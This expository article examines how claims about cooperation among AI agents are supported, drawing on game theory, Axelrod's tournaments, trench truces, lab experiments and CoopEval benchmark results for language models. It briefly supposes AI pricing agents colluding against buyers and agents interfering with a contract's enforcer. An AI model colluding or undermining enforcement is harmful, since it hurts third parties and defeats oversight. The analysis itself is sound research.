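# Empirical and model-derived claims about cooperation among AI agents

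## Games, agents and the kinds of claim made about them

Game theorists, economists and computer scientists all study cooperation among AI agents. An AI agent here is a program that chooses actions, such as setting a price, making a move in a game or editing a file in a software project. When agents act for people who want different things, it matters whether they will give something up for a result that is better for everyone involved. Some researchers build a formal model, which is a mathematical or simulated description of the agents and their incentives, and work out what follows from it. Others let actual systems interact and record what they do. Both kinds of findings tend to be described in the same words, so readers need to take care to tell them apart.

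### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the vocabulary comes from one small game. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark that puts language models into games of this sort, use the following payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
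| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2.

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection earns more in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only his own payoffs to follow this argument. But the argument applies equally to both players, and if both follow it, they get 1 point each instead of the 2 each they could have had by cooperating.

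Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain a point by defecting. Researchers call any situation a social dilemma if each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. A social dilemma may involve many players, and they may choose an amount of money instead of a yes or no.

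Repetition changes the analysis. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented in writing that this result did not imply that defection would be irrational in a single round. He also distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games that might always continue. In a game with a known last round, players have nothing to lose by defecting in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the game instead continues after each round with a continuation probability δ, there is no known last round to reason back from.

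The main setting in *CoopEval* is δ = 0.8, which gives a game of five rounds on average. A player using the grim strategy cooperates until the first defection, then defects for good. Against such a player, cooperating throughout earns 2 points a round, or 10 on average. Defecting from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the four further rounds expected, or 7 on average, so two grim players have no reason to change strategy. With these payoffs, that holds as long as δ is at least one half. Two players who always defect have no reason to change either, because a player who cooperates alone loses a point and gets nothing in return. Repetition makes cooperation possible as an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too.

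### The agents

The simplest agents are hand-written strategies, rules that a person wrote in full. Examples are grim and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat did well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. A person can work out by hand how two such rules will play against each other.

With a learning algorithm, the programmer writes a procedure that adjusts choices towards whatever has scored well so far, and this procedure produces the strategy. Someone usually has to run the algorithm to find out what it will do. According to earlier studies cited by Tewolde and colleagues, algorithms that learn independently of each other tend to end up defecting in social dilemmas played once.

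A language model agent is a large language model that chooses actions. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up. In every round, the experimenters' software sends the model a text with the rules and all players' past moves, then reads the model's new move from the last line of its reply. Nobody wrote the model's strategy, and nobody can derive it from the rules of the game, so researchers have to measure it, and the result may depend on how the text is worded. An advantage is that a language model can play any game that someone can describe in words, whereas a hand-written strategy or a learning algorithm has to be built for its game, which makes it hard to say what "the same agent" would be in a different one.

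### What gets counted as cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is an action, and the natural statistic is the cooperation rate, the share of choices in which an agent cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of seven language models in four social dilemmas, summarises each experiment with a figure of this kind. The rate is always measured under a particular set of payoffs, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) criticises earlier work for characterising a language model by its rate under a single set.

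Others measure the joint payoff. Tewolde and colleagues rescale the points so that players get 0 when all defect and 1 when all cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the cooperation rate and the rescaled payoff agree when averaged over the pair. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperation rate is one half and the total is 3 points, midway between the 2 points for mutual defection and the 4 for mutual cooperation. But the two measures differ for a single agent. The lone defector's rescaled score is 2 and its partner's is −1, so a high individual score may mean only that an agent exploited its partner.

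The measures can also give conflicting results for a whole group. In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. When p is zero, contributions benefit nobody, and a group in which each player contributes an equal share of the target keeps 20 units per player instead of 40. Such a group cooperates perfectly when measured by actions but gets only half the joint payoff it could have had. Four of the five language models in the study contributed at zero risk.

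In research on pricing, the cooperative outcome is a high price, which buyers pay. Sellers who all keep prices up earn more than sellers who undercut each other, and from their side the market looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma. "Cooperation" in this setting is what competition law exists to prevent. Economists usually infer it by comparing the observed price with the price that competition would have produced.

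In software projects and other open-ended work, cooperation often just means that several agents finished a job together. Such a task may involve no temptation to defect. The agents may fail because one misread an instruction, or succeed without any of them giving anything up, so completion rates are weak evidence about social dilemmas unless somebody has shown that the agents' incentives conflicted.

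### Model-derived, empirical and mixed claims

A model-derived claim follows from the assumptions of a formal model, sometimes by proof. Huynh and colleagues prove that for any p below 1 their game has an equilibrium in which the group reaches the target exactly when p is at least one half. Suppose the pool holds exactly the 120 units needed. A player who has contributed x units ends with 40 − x. If he contributed nothing, he would make the group miss the target and would keep his 40 units with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). He has no reason to switch as long as x is at most 40p. Summed over six players, this condition requires 120 to be at most 240p, so p must be at least one half. When p is one half, contributions of 20 units each meet the condition for every player. The proof doesn't rely on experiments, and its result holds in every case that meets the model's conditions.

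The other route is simulation, in which researchers specify the agents and the rules, run the program and observe the results. Axelrod (2005), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, called this a third way of doing science, distinct from deduction and induction. Philosophers disagree about how to classify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* recounts that some treat it as a form of mathematical modelling, while others stress its likeness to experiment. The dispute matters less than it may seem for claims about AI agents. On either view, a simulation can surprise the person who wrote it, but its results still depend on what that person put in and cover only the cases that were run. A learning algorithm in a simulated market falls near the border between empirical and model-derived claims. It is a fact about the program that it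 raised its price, but the claim that similar programs would do so in an actual market depends on the simulated customers and rivals, and is to that extent model-derived.

An empirical claim is about what actual AI systems did. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. In *The Memory Curse*, the experimenters told the agents that another round was very likely (99 per cent, for example), varied how many past rounds the agents could look back on, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times. If cooperation changes between settings, the length of the history is the most likely cause. Researchers who observe AI systems in use can't vary one factor at a time. They study logs, prices or incident reports after the fact and have to reconstruct what the agents knew and what they stood to gain. But the stakes and partners are real, whereas in an experiment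 the researcher invents both.

Mixed claims apply an assumed process to measured behaviour. Huynh and colleagues had different language models play in the same group and measured what each earned. They then calculated which language model would become common in a population whose agents tend to copy whoever earns more. In a population of six, forming a single group, it was the one that contributed least. In a population of thirty that mixes at random, it was one that contributed exactly an equal share, provided the risk was moderate or high. Both calculations used the same measured payoffs and differed only in the assumed population, and neither involved language models actually copying one another.

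### Four sentences that sound alike

A theorem can support the claim that AI agents can sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome of a game is better for every player than one of the game's equilibria, then repeating the game with a high enough δ allows an equilibrium that yields the better outcome's payoffs. Only a mistake in the proof would refute the theorem. As a statement about existing systems, the claim is still weak, because one well-documented case establishes it and no number of failures refutes it. The claim doesn't specify how often agents cooperate, and neither does the theorem, since universal defection remains an equilibrium of the same repeated game.

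"These six agents cooperated" reports an event. It needs a record of the moves and a statement of which measure of cooperation the reporter used, and it loses its support if the record is wrong, for example because the software misread replies. A failed replication would not make it false, but would count against the broader claim that these agents tend to cooperate. A handful of games is weak evidence for that broader claim anyway; Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of agents three times and rest their conclusions on aggregates. The report also does not explain why the agents cooperated. Four of the five language models in the study by Huynh and colleagues contributed about the equal split at every positive level of risk, whether or not the risk was worth insuring against. Six copies of a language model that weighs the stakes can produce the same record as six copies of one that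 always contributes 2 units a round.

The claim that "selection favours cooperative agents" is incomplete without the game the agents play, the rule that turns payoffs into copies and the size of the population. Tewolde and colleagues found selection both for and against cooperation in one set of language models, using replicator dynamics, a rule by which strategies that earn more than average take a growing share of a population. Selection drove out the more cooperative agents in the plain dilemmas, but it raised cooperation sharply once the agents could repeat the game. A critic can challenge such a claim by measuring the payoffs again and getting different ones, by showing that the result reverses under an equally reasonable copying rule, or by showing that the people who choose between AI systems do not choose as the rule assumes.

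"Agents deployed in markets will collude" is a forecast about use, the kind of claim that requires the most evidence. A proof or a simulation can show that collusion is possible. Showing that agents will collude takes prices from markets where they operate, an estimate of what those prices would have been without them, and grounds for ruling out a rise in costs or a surge in demand. It also takes some reason to expect the next market to resemble the ones already studied. Read strictly, the forecast is false if such agents compete on price in even one market. People who make it probably mean that agents will often collude, which can only be confirmed or refuted with a representative set of markets.

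### Why behaviour cannot refute a theorem

If two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and both cooperate, the result casts doubt on whether the payoff table describes their situation or whether they maximize their payoffs. Defection is still dominant in the game as written, because that follows from the table by arithmetic. Theorems are deductions from assumptions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, so a test has to bear on the assumptions or on the choice of game. The payoffs represent each player's own evaluation of the outcomes, including everything the player cares about. A player who cares about the other's winnings is therefore playing a different game, even if the cash amounts match the table.

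In the main example of *Testing game theory* (2000), by the economist Jörgen Weibull, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. If people care only about their own money, the second person should accept even a small share. Many subjects refuse, and early experimenters concluded that the equilibrium concept had failed. Weibull replied that they had rejected several hypotheses together: that the second person prefers a little money to none, that she acts on her preferences, and that the first person knows both of these things, wants the larger share and acts accordingly. Since many people don't have the preferences assumed for the second person, the combined hypotheses were bound to fail. He argued that one can instead test whether the predictions roughly hold where the assumptions roughly hold.

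If every awkward result can be blamed on preferences that nobody had listed, game theory rules out nothing. Guala (2005), in *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?*, denied that the theory is so flexible and held that experiments had refuted it. His argument concerns reciprocity. Whether an act was kind depends on what else the person could have done, and he argued that the standard construction of payoffs cannot take that into account. Even if he is right, the experiments refute game theory only as an account of how people behave, and its deductions remain valid.

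Weibull's bundle is somewhat easier to separate with language models, because an experimenter can change the instructions and rerun the game. The basic prompt used by Huynh and colleagues did not give the agent a goal. When they added that only its own final payoff mattered, most of the language models contributed less at zero risk, while neutral wording alone had no such effect. Part of the puzzling generosity therefore came from leaving the goal unstated. Ignorance explains less of it, because several of the language models correctly identified the better-paying option at different levels of risk when asked separately, yet their contributions hardly changed.

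Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, which brings the experiment close to the assumptions behind dominance. Under that instruction, the newer language models defected in the unrepeated games, usually every time. The textbook prediction described those models well in that setting, but not GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In some of its written reasoning, GPT-4o correctly identified the dominant action and then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

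## What a formal model of cooperation can explain

If no behaviour can refute a theorem about cooperation, what can we learn about behaviour from such theorems, or from simulations of the same games? Philosophers and social scientists were arguing about this long before language models existed, using evidence from soldiers, fish and paid volunteers.

*Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, by the philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), concludes that the game has explained very little. The JSTOR archive listed almost 16,000 articles on it since 1960, but Northcott and Alexandrova found hardly any careful attempts to explain a particular event outside the laboratory. They take explaining an event to mean identifying its causes. Calling an event a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore means claiming that the payoffs, the players' beliefs and their rationality together caused it, and that a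 change in any of these would have led to a different outcome. Showing that the facts are consistent with the game is not enough, they argue, because the facts of the war they examine are presumably also consistent with the law of gravity.

### Truces in the trenches

Their main case is the most famous attempt at such an explanation. On parts of the Western Front in the First World War, enemy units kept informal truces despite constant pressure from their senior commanders. Some units stopped fighting altogether, while others held their fire at mealtimes or spared certain areas. The historian Tony Ashworth described this "live-and-let-live" system in 1980, using letters, archives and interviews with veterans. In a 1984 book, Axelrod drew on Ashworth's material to argue that the two sides were playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with no known last round, and that truces should be expected in such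 a game.

Much of the soldiers' behavior fits the model. When one side broke a truce, the other retaliated, but only on a limited scale. Soldiers showed their skill by shooting up a barn, which kept the threat credible without hurting anyone. Cooperation in a repeated game also depends on the players meeting again, so it mattered that experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules, which allowed a truce to continue even as individual men came and went.

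Axelrod's best evidence is how the truces ended. The high command began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches, which it could verify because each raid produced either prisoners or casualties. Soldiers could no longer pretend to fight, retaliation escalated, and the truces collapsed. This comes close to the kind of evidence that Northcott and Alexandrova ask for, since the high command changed a condition that matters in the game and the outcome changed with it. But in Ashworth's account, the raids also replaced trust with mistrust, made it harder to signal peaceful intentions and stirred up aggression that informal groups had kept in check. The collapse is therefore consistent with Axelrod's account but does not favour it over Ashworth's.

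Other facts fit the model badly. Retaliation was typically three times as strong as the original breach, whereas tit-for-tat returns one defection for one. Two tit-for-tat players never break a truce, yet breaches were common, and soldiers had to develop ways of restoring calm. The truces also acquired rituals and a moral tone that made them stronger. Axelrod acknowledged this and thought the moral element would be easiest to represent as a change in the payoffs, which might amount to a different game. Most seriously, Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the game does not explain why most of the front went without them.

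Ashworth does explain which units made truces and why the truces were often breached. Truces arose overwhelmingly between non-elite units, because elite units had different attitudes and incentives. Breaches were frequent because the artillery had different incentives from the front-line infantry, and because units could not fully control their hotheads. Infantry also learned to have their own gunners shell the opposing infantry, who would then press the gunners on their side to stop firing. This worked better than attacking the distant guns.

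A defender of Axelrod could reply that elite units had different payoffs, so only the stretches of the front held by non-elite units were Prisoner's Dilemmas. That is reasonable, but most of the explanation then comes from knowing what each unit wanted, which Ashworth learned from the archives.

Northcott and Alexandrova also deny that the game was a useful guide to research, because the soldiers already understood reciprocity. One of them wrote a story in which a British soldier, ordered to carry out a raid, brings the Germans their stray dog and offers it with some money in exchange for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans decline but hand over a fresh corpse on condition that it is decently buried, and the raid is officially recorded as having taken place. The writer plainly understood reciprocity without game theory. But the soldiers presumably took reciprocity for granted because they relied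 on it, so it remains among the causes of the truces. The critics have shown that the game added little to a case with an excellent historical record, but their argument is weaker for cases where the participants left no letters.

### The tournaments behind the prediction

Axelrod based his prediction of truces on his computer tournaments. The game alone does not predict them, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when the game is repeated. In the first tournament, 14 invited programs played 200-round matches against each other, copies of themselves and a program that moved at random, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. In the second, 63 programs played matches whose length the entrants did not know in advance. Tit-for-tat won both. Axelrod attributed this to its being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

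Tit-for-tat can at best tie with the partner it is playing, because it defects against a cooperating partner only after that partner has done the same to it. It can therefore win a tournament only when total points decide the result. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-analysed the scores of Axelrod's first tournament. When they counted how many partners each program had outscored, tit-for-tat came last. They then kept the points but changed the format, dividing the programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sending the group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these competitions, and the program that had originally ranked second won 30 per cent.

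The second tournament holds up better. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the surviving code and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate variant submitted by Otto Borufsen won about 31 per cent. But the paper also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries did well against more varied opponents. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and these strategies won standard tournaments. *How Models Fail* (Arnold, 2015) cites a result in which the unforgiving grim strategy wins against a field of every strategy up to a certain level of complexity.

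A tournament result is therefore a model-derived claim about one set of opponents under one scoring rule. Applying it to the trenches requires showing that soldiers faced a similar mix of opponents. According to Northcott and Alexandrova, nobody has redone the trench analysis with the better simulations available since.

### Simulations without applications

Arnold already doubted the method when he simulated the repeated game for his doctoral thesis. He argues that thirty years of such simulations have produced practically no successful applications to real cooperation. The usual counterexample is a 1987 study in which the biologist Manfred Milinski used tit-for-tat to explain how sticklebacks inspect a predator. Ten years later, Milinski and a colleague more or less conceded that nobody could get the data needed to confirm or reject that explanation. A 1997 book surveying animal cooperation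 listed over two dozen variants of the game and, on Arnold's reading, found no animal to which any of them successfully applied. Northcott and Alexandrova report much the same in biology, though one of the critical reviews they cite makes an exception for a study of an RNA virus.

Arnold thinks researchers carried on because they built each simulation in response to another one. They took a known set-up, changed a detail and reported a surprising result. Rudolf Schüßler, for example, showed that cooperators can succeed even when cheaters may leave before anyone punishes them. The cheaters do badly because they have to find their next partner in a pool made up mostly of other cheaters. Arnold himself found that unconditional cooperators can do best if the retaliating strategies drive out the defectors but also hurt each other by accident. He argues that such surprises are to be expected when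 researchers have so much freedom to choose their assumptions.

Arnold then answers the justifications he has heard from modellers, mostly in conversation, and admits that nobody has put them in their strongest form. He dismisses some quickly. Journals and citations show only that a method is popular. Physicists also use mathematical models, but they test them rigorously against measurements. Our limited knowledge of society doesn't justify a poor method where a better one exists, such as Ashworth's, and historians explain wars without formal models. Some modellers say that failures are instructive, but he replies that researchers were still praising Axelrod's tournaments as a great success in 2010. The modeller Joshua Epstein has argued that modelling teaches scientists to expose their claims to refutation, and Arnold answers that this tradition rarely did so.

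The argument for a division of labour, in which theorists supply formal models and others test them, is harder to dismiss. Arnold replies that theorists who ignore what can be measured may build models that nobody could test, and the stickleback example supports his point. Modellers also say that every model simplifies. Arnold accepts this, but requires a formal model to capture all the factors that decide the outcome, or at least to isolate a few whose effects can be told apart from the rest. Little social science would meet the first requirement, but laboratory experiments could meet the second because the experimenter sets the payoffs and the number of rounds.

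### What people do in the laboratory

In *Direct reciprocity among humans*, Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) compare the theory of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with experiments in which people play it for money. They find that the theory gives a good description of when people cooperate. An analysis of 15 studies found that in games without a known end, cooperation rises with the probability of another round, as formal models predict. It also rises with the reward for mutual cooperation and falls with the temptation to defect.

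In games with a known last round, people often cooperate even though the textbook argument implies defection from the start. They learn to defect early in games of two or four rounds, but in longer games they keep cooperating until three or four rounds before the end. In one online experiment, participants played ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days, and even in the last days cooperation stayed high until round eight. Another formal model accounts for this better. In it, a player can benefit from cooperating until the partner defects if there is even a small chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator. Many participants seem to follow a rule of this kind, cooperating up to a certain round unless their partner defects first.

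Experiments have not confirmed all of the models' predictions. In experiments, cooperation falls even when mistaken moves are rare, although in theory a low rate of mistakes can sometimes help it. Several large experiments also found little sign of the protective clusters that theorists expected cooperators to form on a fixed network.

The theory does much worse at predicting strategies in games without a known end. Most evolutionary simulations predict that people will use win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move if that move earned at least the reward for mutual cooperation and otherwise switches. This strategy copes well with mistakes, because if one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But in experiments people mostly use constant defection, grim, or tit-for-tat and its variants. Rossetti and Hilbe found little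 evidence of win-stay lose-shift, even where the theory strongly favours it. Strategies are hard to identify, since two people who cooperate throughout could be following any of several rules. Some experimenters introduced errors on purpose, which makes the rules easier to tell apart, but win-stay lose-shift did not show up there either.

Northcott and Alexandrova would not accept that these experiments vindicate the game. They say that most laboratory work on it studies what has to be added to it, such as friendship or the labels on the choices, and that laboratory results do not automatically carry over to firms or soldiers. Those objections are fair, but the experiments do show that a formal model can correctly predict the direction of an effect when someone has made its main conditions hold. This would have been hard to show with field cases.

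### Possibility, correction and agreement

A proof that an outcome is possible, which defenders of formal models often say the models provide, may explain very little in repeated games. The folk theorem shows that with a high enough continuation probability, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least the payoff of mutual defection. This result is consistent with both the truces on a quarter of the front and the absence of truces on the rest.

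A proof that an outcome is possible matters more when somebody has claimed it is impossible. Schüßler aimed his simulation at sociologists who held that rational egoists could not sustain cooperation. Arnold objects that such sociologists rely on detailed evidence about people, which a logical possibility does not refute. A perpetual motion machine is also logically possible, but the laws of nature rule it out. One counterexample is enough to defeat the sociologists' argument if it rests on self-interest alone, but not if it rests on evidence about what people are like.

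A formal model can also correct a faulty inference. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that a group can do badly even when all its members do what is best for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the point is not limited to selfish people, because members who rationally pursue any goals may each achieve less than if they had not. Northcott and Alexandrova mention that the game has been praised from the beginning for making this clear. A single payoff table is enough to make the correction, which needs no field evidence because the mistake was one of logic. Arnold says much the same about reciprocity, which the biologist Robert Trivers had captured in one simple equation in 1971. Some of the later work was useful in a smaller way, by showing that Axelrod's general advice did not follow from his tournaments.

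Many simulations can agree on a result because they share an arbitrary assumption. Most evolutionary simulations favoured win-stay lose-shift, but people hardly use it. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest, as one of several possible reasons, that many of these simulations assume new strategies appear rarely, which makes them more efficient to run. Nearly everyone in the simulated population then uses the same strategy at any given time, and this favours equilibrium strategies such as win-stay lose-shift. Human groups are more varied, and tit-for-tat may do better in them because it is harder to exploit. If this is the reason, the agreement was no evidence about people, because every simulation with the same assumption would have made the same error.

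If simulations differ in how much the players remember and all reach the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on memory. If they all assume that new strategies are rare, their agreement still supports a conditional claim, that win-stay lose-shift tends to spread where new strategies are rare. Before applying this claim to people, or to language model agents in simulated selection, someone has to vary that assumption or measure whether it holds. Arnold treats robustness as only one of several conditions that a simulation must meet before anyone can apply it, which seems right. Formal models also agreed that cooperation rises with the continuation probability, but that claim is believable because of the experiments.

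### Explaining, predicting and designing

People disagree about what a formal model can explain partly because they want different things from it. To explain the truces on the Western Front, Axelrod had to identify what caused them and give reasons for preferring those causes to others. Prediction requires less, because a model can correctly predict, for example, that people will cooperate more when another round becomes more likely, even if it is wrong about the strategies they use.

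That works only as long as the players' choice of strategy doesn't affect their payoffs. With the payoffs from the table at the start, a pair of players who both use win-stay lose-shift, tit-for-tat or grim will earn 2 points each per round until one of them defects by mistake. After that, the win-stay lose-shift players soon return to 2, the tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5, and the grim players drop to 1. A forecast that assumes the wrong strategy could be accurate for a hundred rounds and then fail after one mistaken defection.

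A designer can instead change the situation to fit the formal model. One weakness of the trench case was that Axelrod argued only briefly and informally that the payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The builder of a marketplace for software agents, however, can set many of the payoffs. Suppose that two agents sign a contract under which a defector pays a fine of 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 1 point and cooperating still earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns −1 and cooperating earns 0. Cooperation is now the dominant action, provided that somebody enforces the contract so that defectors do pay the fine. Northcott and Alexandrova warn that advice drawn from the game is good only if the game describes the situation accurately, and here the builder has some power to make it accurate. They also mention that others have credited formal models of rational choice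 with usefully guiding the design of spectrum auctions.

This result assumes that the contract is enforced. If the enforcer notices a defection with probability q, the expected fine is 2q, which must exceed the 1 point that a player gains by defecting, so q must be above one half. The calculation also covers only the two listed actions, but an agent may find a way to harm its partner that the contract does not mention, or may interfere with the enforcer. It also assumes that agents choose the action with the highest payoff, which GPT-4o did not reliably do, so experiments have to measure whether language model agents will sign such contracts and keep to them. Even a contract that works perfectly may be bad for people outside it, since two sellers could use the same kind of contract to keep their prices high.

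## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts: the theorem and the measurements

A contract with fines needs someone to collect them. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation without an enforcer, because each can punish a defection by refusing to cooperate afterwards. This threat deters defection only if the game is likely enough to continue, and the payoffs determine the probability required.

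### How likely the next round has to be

Suppose two grim players face the payoffs given earlier. A second round takes place with probability δ, a third with probability δ², and so on. A player who cooperates throughout therefore expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects in the first round gets 3 points and then faces a partner who never cooperates again. The best reply to such a partner is to keep defecting for 1 point a round, and these later points add up to δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

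2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2, the threshold stated earlier. Waiting to defect doesn't help, because a pair that is still cooperating faces the same comparison in every round.

For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Many experiments use T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, with 0 for a player who cooperates alone, which also gives a threshold of 1/2. No punishment is harsher than grim's, and gentler rules need a higher δ. With these payoffs, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat gets 5 and 0 points in turn, which beats steady cooperation when δ is below 2/3. Against win-stay lose-shift, a single defection gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round, so it is worthwhile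 whenever the next round might not happen.

The calculation also assumes that each player knows the other is playing grim. Suppose a player thinks the partner plays grim with probability q and otherwise always defects. At δ = 0.8, playing grim earns 3 points more than constant defection if the partner plays grim (10 instead of 7) and 1 point less if the partner always defects, so it is worthwhile only if q is at least 1/4. For any δ the requirement is q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, or 43 per cent at δ = 0.7 and 11 per cent at δ = 0.9. At δ = 1/2 the player has to be certain that the partner plays grim. A player can therefore have good reason to defect even when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

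### What the folk theorem adds

By the folk theorem, almost any outcome can occur in an equilibrium if δ is high enough. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can reach different pairs of average payoffs by moving between the cells of the payoff table. If both payoffs in a pair are above 1 point a round, some equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to that pair.

Many of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in every third round. The cooperator averages 1⅓ points and the other player 2⅓. If both will defect permanently once either departs from this pattern, and δ is high enough, the exploited player does better to keep cooperating. The theorem therefore does not determine whether two patient players will cooperate, settle into an unequal pattern or defect throughout, which is an equilibrium at every value of δ. Predicting which will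 happen requires a further assumption about how players come to expect the same equilibrium.

### Four mechanisms and one theorem

Tewolde and colleagues use the same kind of threat to show that four mechanisms can keep cooperation from failing: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. Under repetition, the same players meet again and see what everyone did before.

Under reputation, players meet new partners in every round but see a record of each partner's past games. Tewolde and colleagues use two versions. In Reputation−, the record covers only the partner's own games. In Reputation+, it also covers the past games of the agents whom the partner played, and of their partners in turn. The extra information helps players distinguish an agent that cheated from one that punished a cheat. In the strategy behind the proof, every agent starts out labelled good and becomes bad by defecting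 when all its partners in that round are good. Players cooperate with good agents and defect against bad ones. To apply this rule after seeing an agent defect, players need to know whether its partners were good or bad.

Under mediation, players can let a mediator whose plan they know in advance choose their move. A suitable mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If your partner delegates, you get 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for yourself. If your partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for you, as you would have done anyway. A mediator that cooperated even for a lone delegator would be useless, because the other player could choose not to delegate and then defect.

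A contract sets payments between the players that depend on their actions, and it takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose each player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other. When both cooperate, the payments cancel and each ends with 2 points. When only one defects, the defector ends with 1 point instead of 3, and the partner with 2 instead of 0. Cooperation now earns 2 points and defection 1, whatever the other player does. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that payments players can promise unilaterally do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it matters that both have to sign.

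Theorem 1 in *CoopEval*, described earlier for repetition, also holds for mediation, contracts and, if δ is high enough, Reputation+. Under each of them, players can get the payoffs of an outcome that they all prefer to the original equilibrium, in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In this stricter kind of equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing strategy at any point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when everyone follows the equilibrium. This rules out threats that a player would rather not carry out. The threat to return to mutual defection is allowed, because no player gains by cooperating alone.

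For Reputation−, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that the cooperative outcome is an ordinary equilibrium. The same weaker result holds for versions of repetition and Reputation+ in which players see only a limited number of past rounds, if this number and δ are large enough. Their experiments used these limited versions.

Universal defection is also an equilibrium under mediation and contracts. An agent gains nothing by delegating to the mediator described above if no one else does, and a contract that only one agent has signed has no effect.

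### What six language models did

The agents in the experiment were Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o from OpenAI, Qwen3-30B from Alibaba, and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, both with and without reasoning. They played in every possible combination, including cross-play, where agents face partners other than copies of themselves. Three runs of each combination produced more than 50,000 decisions. Agents were told to maximise their own points, and the actions had neutral labels such as A0 and A1. Agents gave a probability for each action, and the software drew the move from those probabilities.

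For repetition and reputation, the prompt gave an 80 per cent chance of another round and showed what had happened in the last three. However, the software always ran 15 rounds and weighted each one by the chance that the game would have lasted that long. This avoids the noise from games ending early by chance. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design, all the agents voted, and they then played once under the winning design.

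There were three games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the public goods game, each of three players can give up 1 point to give everyone half a point. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets that number minus 2. Undercutting the other player therefore earns more than matching, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The threshold formula gives 1/2 for the public goods game, 1/4 for the Traveler's Dilemma and 5/8 for the trust game, where the second player has the strongest temptation. A δ of 0.8 exceeds all three.

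The table gives the average payoffs on the rescaled range introduced earlier, from 0 (all defect) to 1 (all cooperate).

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Reputation+** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Reputation−** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
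| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

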